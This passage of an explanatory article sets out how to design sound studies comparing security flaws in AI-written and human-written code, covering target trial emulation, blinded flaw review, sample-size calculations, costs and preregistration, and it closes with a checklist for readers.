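Before collecting any data, the researchers should write down the experiment they would run if they could. Epidemiologists call this target trial emulation. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026) explains that observational studies often begin with an available database and a broad comparison, whereas this method begins with the experiment's design. *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* illustrates the method with a comparison of two types of drug for patients with advanced kidney disease. Its table lists each part of a hypothetical randomised trial beside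 a way to imitate it with a Swedish patient registry.

The same exercise is useful for code because it forces researchers to name something that a person could actually assign. Nobody can assign a project to "have AI-written code", but an experimenter could tell a team to start using an agent. A plan might look like this:

| | Ideal experiment | Imitation with project records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible projects | Active projects that have not used an agent | The same, judged only by records from before the start |
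| Options compared | Start using an agent now, or carry on without one | First recorded use this month, or no use so far |
| Assignment | Random | The team's own choice, with matching on language, size, growth, experience and review habits |
| Follow-up | Six months from assignment | Six months from first use, and the same months for the matched projects |
| Outcome | Confirmed flaws in merged changes | The same, with identical checks in both groups |
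| Main comparison | Groups as assigned, even if a team stops using the agent | Groups as classified at the start, with the same rule |

Data from before adoption would show whether the two groups were already diverging. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) uses a similar window for Java projects, with six months on either side of the month of adoption. Its main outcome is the number of design problems per thousand lines, so an agent could appear to improve a project just by adding harmless code. Studies should therefore report the total number of problems as well as the rate.

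Agarwal and colleagues used much the same before-and-after method as He and colleagues did for Cursor, but dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent. They found 18% more static-analysis warnings after adoption in 401 projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool. In 117 projects that had already used AI editors, the estimate was 19% more, but its 95% interval runs from about 5% fewer to 49% more. As in the Cursor study, the warnings cover all kinds of problems, not only security.

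The study included only projects with at least ten pull requests by agents, to make sure that adopters had really used them. But nobody could have known at the start which projects would reach ten. Suppose 100 teams try an agent, and warnings rise by 30% in half the projects and by 10% in the others. If the teams with the larger rise give up after a few pull requests, the study will include only the other half and report a rise of 10%, when the average effect of starting was 20%. If the teams with the smaller rise give up instead, it will report 30%. An experimenter would keep all 100 projects in the analysis, and an observational study that imitates an experiment should do the same.

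According to Cashin, Hansford and colleagues in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, planning this way should prevent biases that come from misusing the data. It does not remove confounding, but it lets researchers concentrate on that problem, along with measurement error and missing data. They also advise against the phrase "emulated trial", which could make readers think the study randomly assigned the treatment.

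Agarwal and colleagues' data contain signs of such remaining differences. Projects that had already used AI editors had significantly higher code complexity than expected two months before they adopted the agent. The researchers call such isolated differences "concerning", though they don't see a clear violation of parallel trends. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) regrouped the same projects by whether they had saved instructions for AI tools. The 273 projects with instructions were far more popular and active than the 236 without. Teams that write such instructions may also test and review more carefully, so studies should also match projects on those habits where the records allow.

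### Rules for measuring flaws

In all three protocols, more than one analyser should scan both groups, with identical versions and rules. Coverage can easily differ between languages. In Andročec's experiment, static tools reported about 7 findings per application in JavaScript and Python but only 0.6 in PHP, largely because he had no scanner for outside PHP packages and the main PHP analyser found almost nothing. When he tested the running applications, all three languages had about 11 findings each. If people wrote more PHP and models more JavaScript, the static results would make the models look far worse.

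Reviewers should check samples without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. Removing comments and commit messages and running all the code through the same automatic formatter help hide this. Asking reviewers to guess the author afterwards would show whether these steps worked.

They also need to read code from both groups that the analysers did not flag, because error rates can differ between people's code and models' code. Suppose analysers flag 200 of 2,000 AI-written changes and 160 of 2,000 human ones. Reviewers confirm half of the flagged AI-written changes and 60% of the flagged human ones. They also find flaws in 2% of the unflagged AI-written changes and 3% of the unflagged human ones:

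- AI: 100 + 0.02 × 1,800 = 136 flawed changes, or 6.8%
- Human: 96 + 0.03 × 1,840 ≈ 151 flawed changes, or 7.6%

The analysers flagged 25% more AI-written changes than human-written ones, but the corrected flaw rate is about 10% lower for AI-written changes. The correction is also uncertain, because a 2% rate in a sample of 200 unflagged changes is based on only four flaws. The samples must therefore be large. Attacking a random subset of the running programs would then show how many of the confirmed flaws are exploitable.

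Researchers should report results per task and per line, separate severe flaws from minor ones, and state how many answers failed, were empty or never arrived. Andročec kept the 14 applications that did not build or start properly instead of repairing or dropping them. He also showed why a single denominator isn't enough. In his paired JavaScript applications, the security paragraph raised high-severity warnings about outside packages by 79% per application but lowered them by 18% per declared package.

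### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose a team wants to tell a flaw rate of 5% from one of 7.5%, a ratio of 1.5. It wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it exists (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The usual approximation for the number of independent tasks per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two flaw rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.05 and 0.075, n is about 1,470.

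But tasks by the same developer are not independent, because some people make more mistakes than others. If each developer does m tasks and the correlation between one developer's results is ρ, the team must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 tasks each and a correlation of 0.1, that is

1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

The study then needs about 4,250 tasks per group, which means 213 developers per group and 426 in all. Half of the quantitative studies that Ortloff and colleagues reviewed had 65 participants or fewer.

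Assigning tasks rather than developers to each condition would allow a much smaller study, because differences between developers largely cancel out. If the tool has a similar effect on everyone, the multiplier becomes 1 − ρ = 0.9, and about 133 developers doing 20 tasks each would be enough. The reduction is smaller if the effect varies between developers or if they carry habits from one condition to the other. METR's experiment on speed covered a little over 800 tasks. An experiment of that size could reliably detect only a doubling of the flaw rate, from 5% to 10%.

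Comparing rates of rarer flaws requires larger samples. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.5% of the agents' pull requests it examined caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities in a project, including any that fixed one flaw and added another. If the rates were 1.5% and 2.25%, the ratio would still be 1.5, but the team would need about 5,100 independent tasks per group.

### Money, changing models and missing volunteers

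Human participants account for most of the cost. Egli and Balebako spent about $10 on their models' answers, whereas the study with 426 developers would cost about $850,000 in pay alone if a task takes two hours and developers earn METR's rate of $50 an hour. Assigning tasks instead would reduce that to about $270,000. Recruitment is also difficult. Jost and colleagues needed 2,138 invitations to get 159 usable participants, so at the same rate 426 would take more than 5,700.

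A study this large takes months, and the tools will change while it runs. Claude Code went through ten releases while Andročec was generating his applications. He built the two versions of each application back to back, so in 196 of 200 pairs both came from the same release. In an experiment with developers, both groups should likewise work during the same weeks. Researchers can keep a model fixed if they can download its weights, but people may no longer be using it by the time the results appear. If researchers let the tool update, they measure its average effect over the study period, which is closer to what users experience.

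The hardest part may be finding developers willing to work without AI. METR considers its data an unreliable guide to AI's current effect on speed, mainly because developers refused to take part or withheld tasks. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. The missing tasks could bias a security comparison in either direction, since they could be tedious and safe or large and risky.

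METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks. Researchers could also forbid AI for one task in five instead of one in two. That would require about 56% more tasks for the same statistical power, but developers might be more willing to accept it. For a team that will use AI regardless, it may be more useful to compare ways of working with it, for example with and without a mandatory human security review.

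### Plans and funders

Publishing the plan before seeing the results makes it harder to choose the outcome, denominator or subgroup that gives the most striking number. This matters because, of the 41 studies examined by Ortloff and colleagues that used hypothesis tests, 31 did not correct for running several tests, although some may not have needed to.

Publishing a study plan early gives critics a chance to object while the team can still change course. Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel (2026) offer a good example in *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests*. Their plan describes how they will scan the code before and after each relevant pull request, and how two of them will independently label two samples of 360. They say what they will do if the provider withdraws the language model they intend to use, and they name their funder, the Dutch science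 foundation NWO. However, the plan treats every account that is not a known bot or agent as human, so unlabelled AI-written code could end up in the human group.

A smaller project can at least fix its tasks in advance. Andročec saved a digital fingerprint of his 100 application descriptions before generating any code, so any later change to them would be detectable.

A study should disclose who funded it, who chose the tasks and tools, and whether the sponsor could delay or block publication. Many of the best-known figures come from companies that sell products for finding flaws or secrets in code. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a good reason to publish the results for each task, so that others can recalculate the figures.

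### A checklist for readers

- **Question:** Does the study compare a model with people, developers with and without a tool, or labelled code with other code?
- **Baseline:** Who wrote the human code, and did they have the same task and information as the model?
- **Tasks:** Did anyone choose the tasks because a person or a model had failed on them, or because they invite flaws?
- **Authorship:** How do the researchers know who wrote the code, and how much AI-written code could be in the human group?
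- **Flaws:** Did reviewers check findings and unflagged code in both groups without knowing the author?
- **Denominator:** Would the answer change if the rate were per task, per line or per developer?
- **Missing results:** What happened to broken code, empty answers and people who dropped out?
- **Size:** How many separate tasks, projects and developers are behind the figure, and how wide is the interval?
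- **Date:** Which model and tool did the researchers test, and do people still use them?
- **Independence:** Who paid, did the researchers publish a plan first, and can others check the data?
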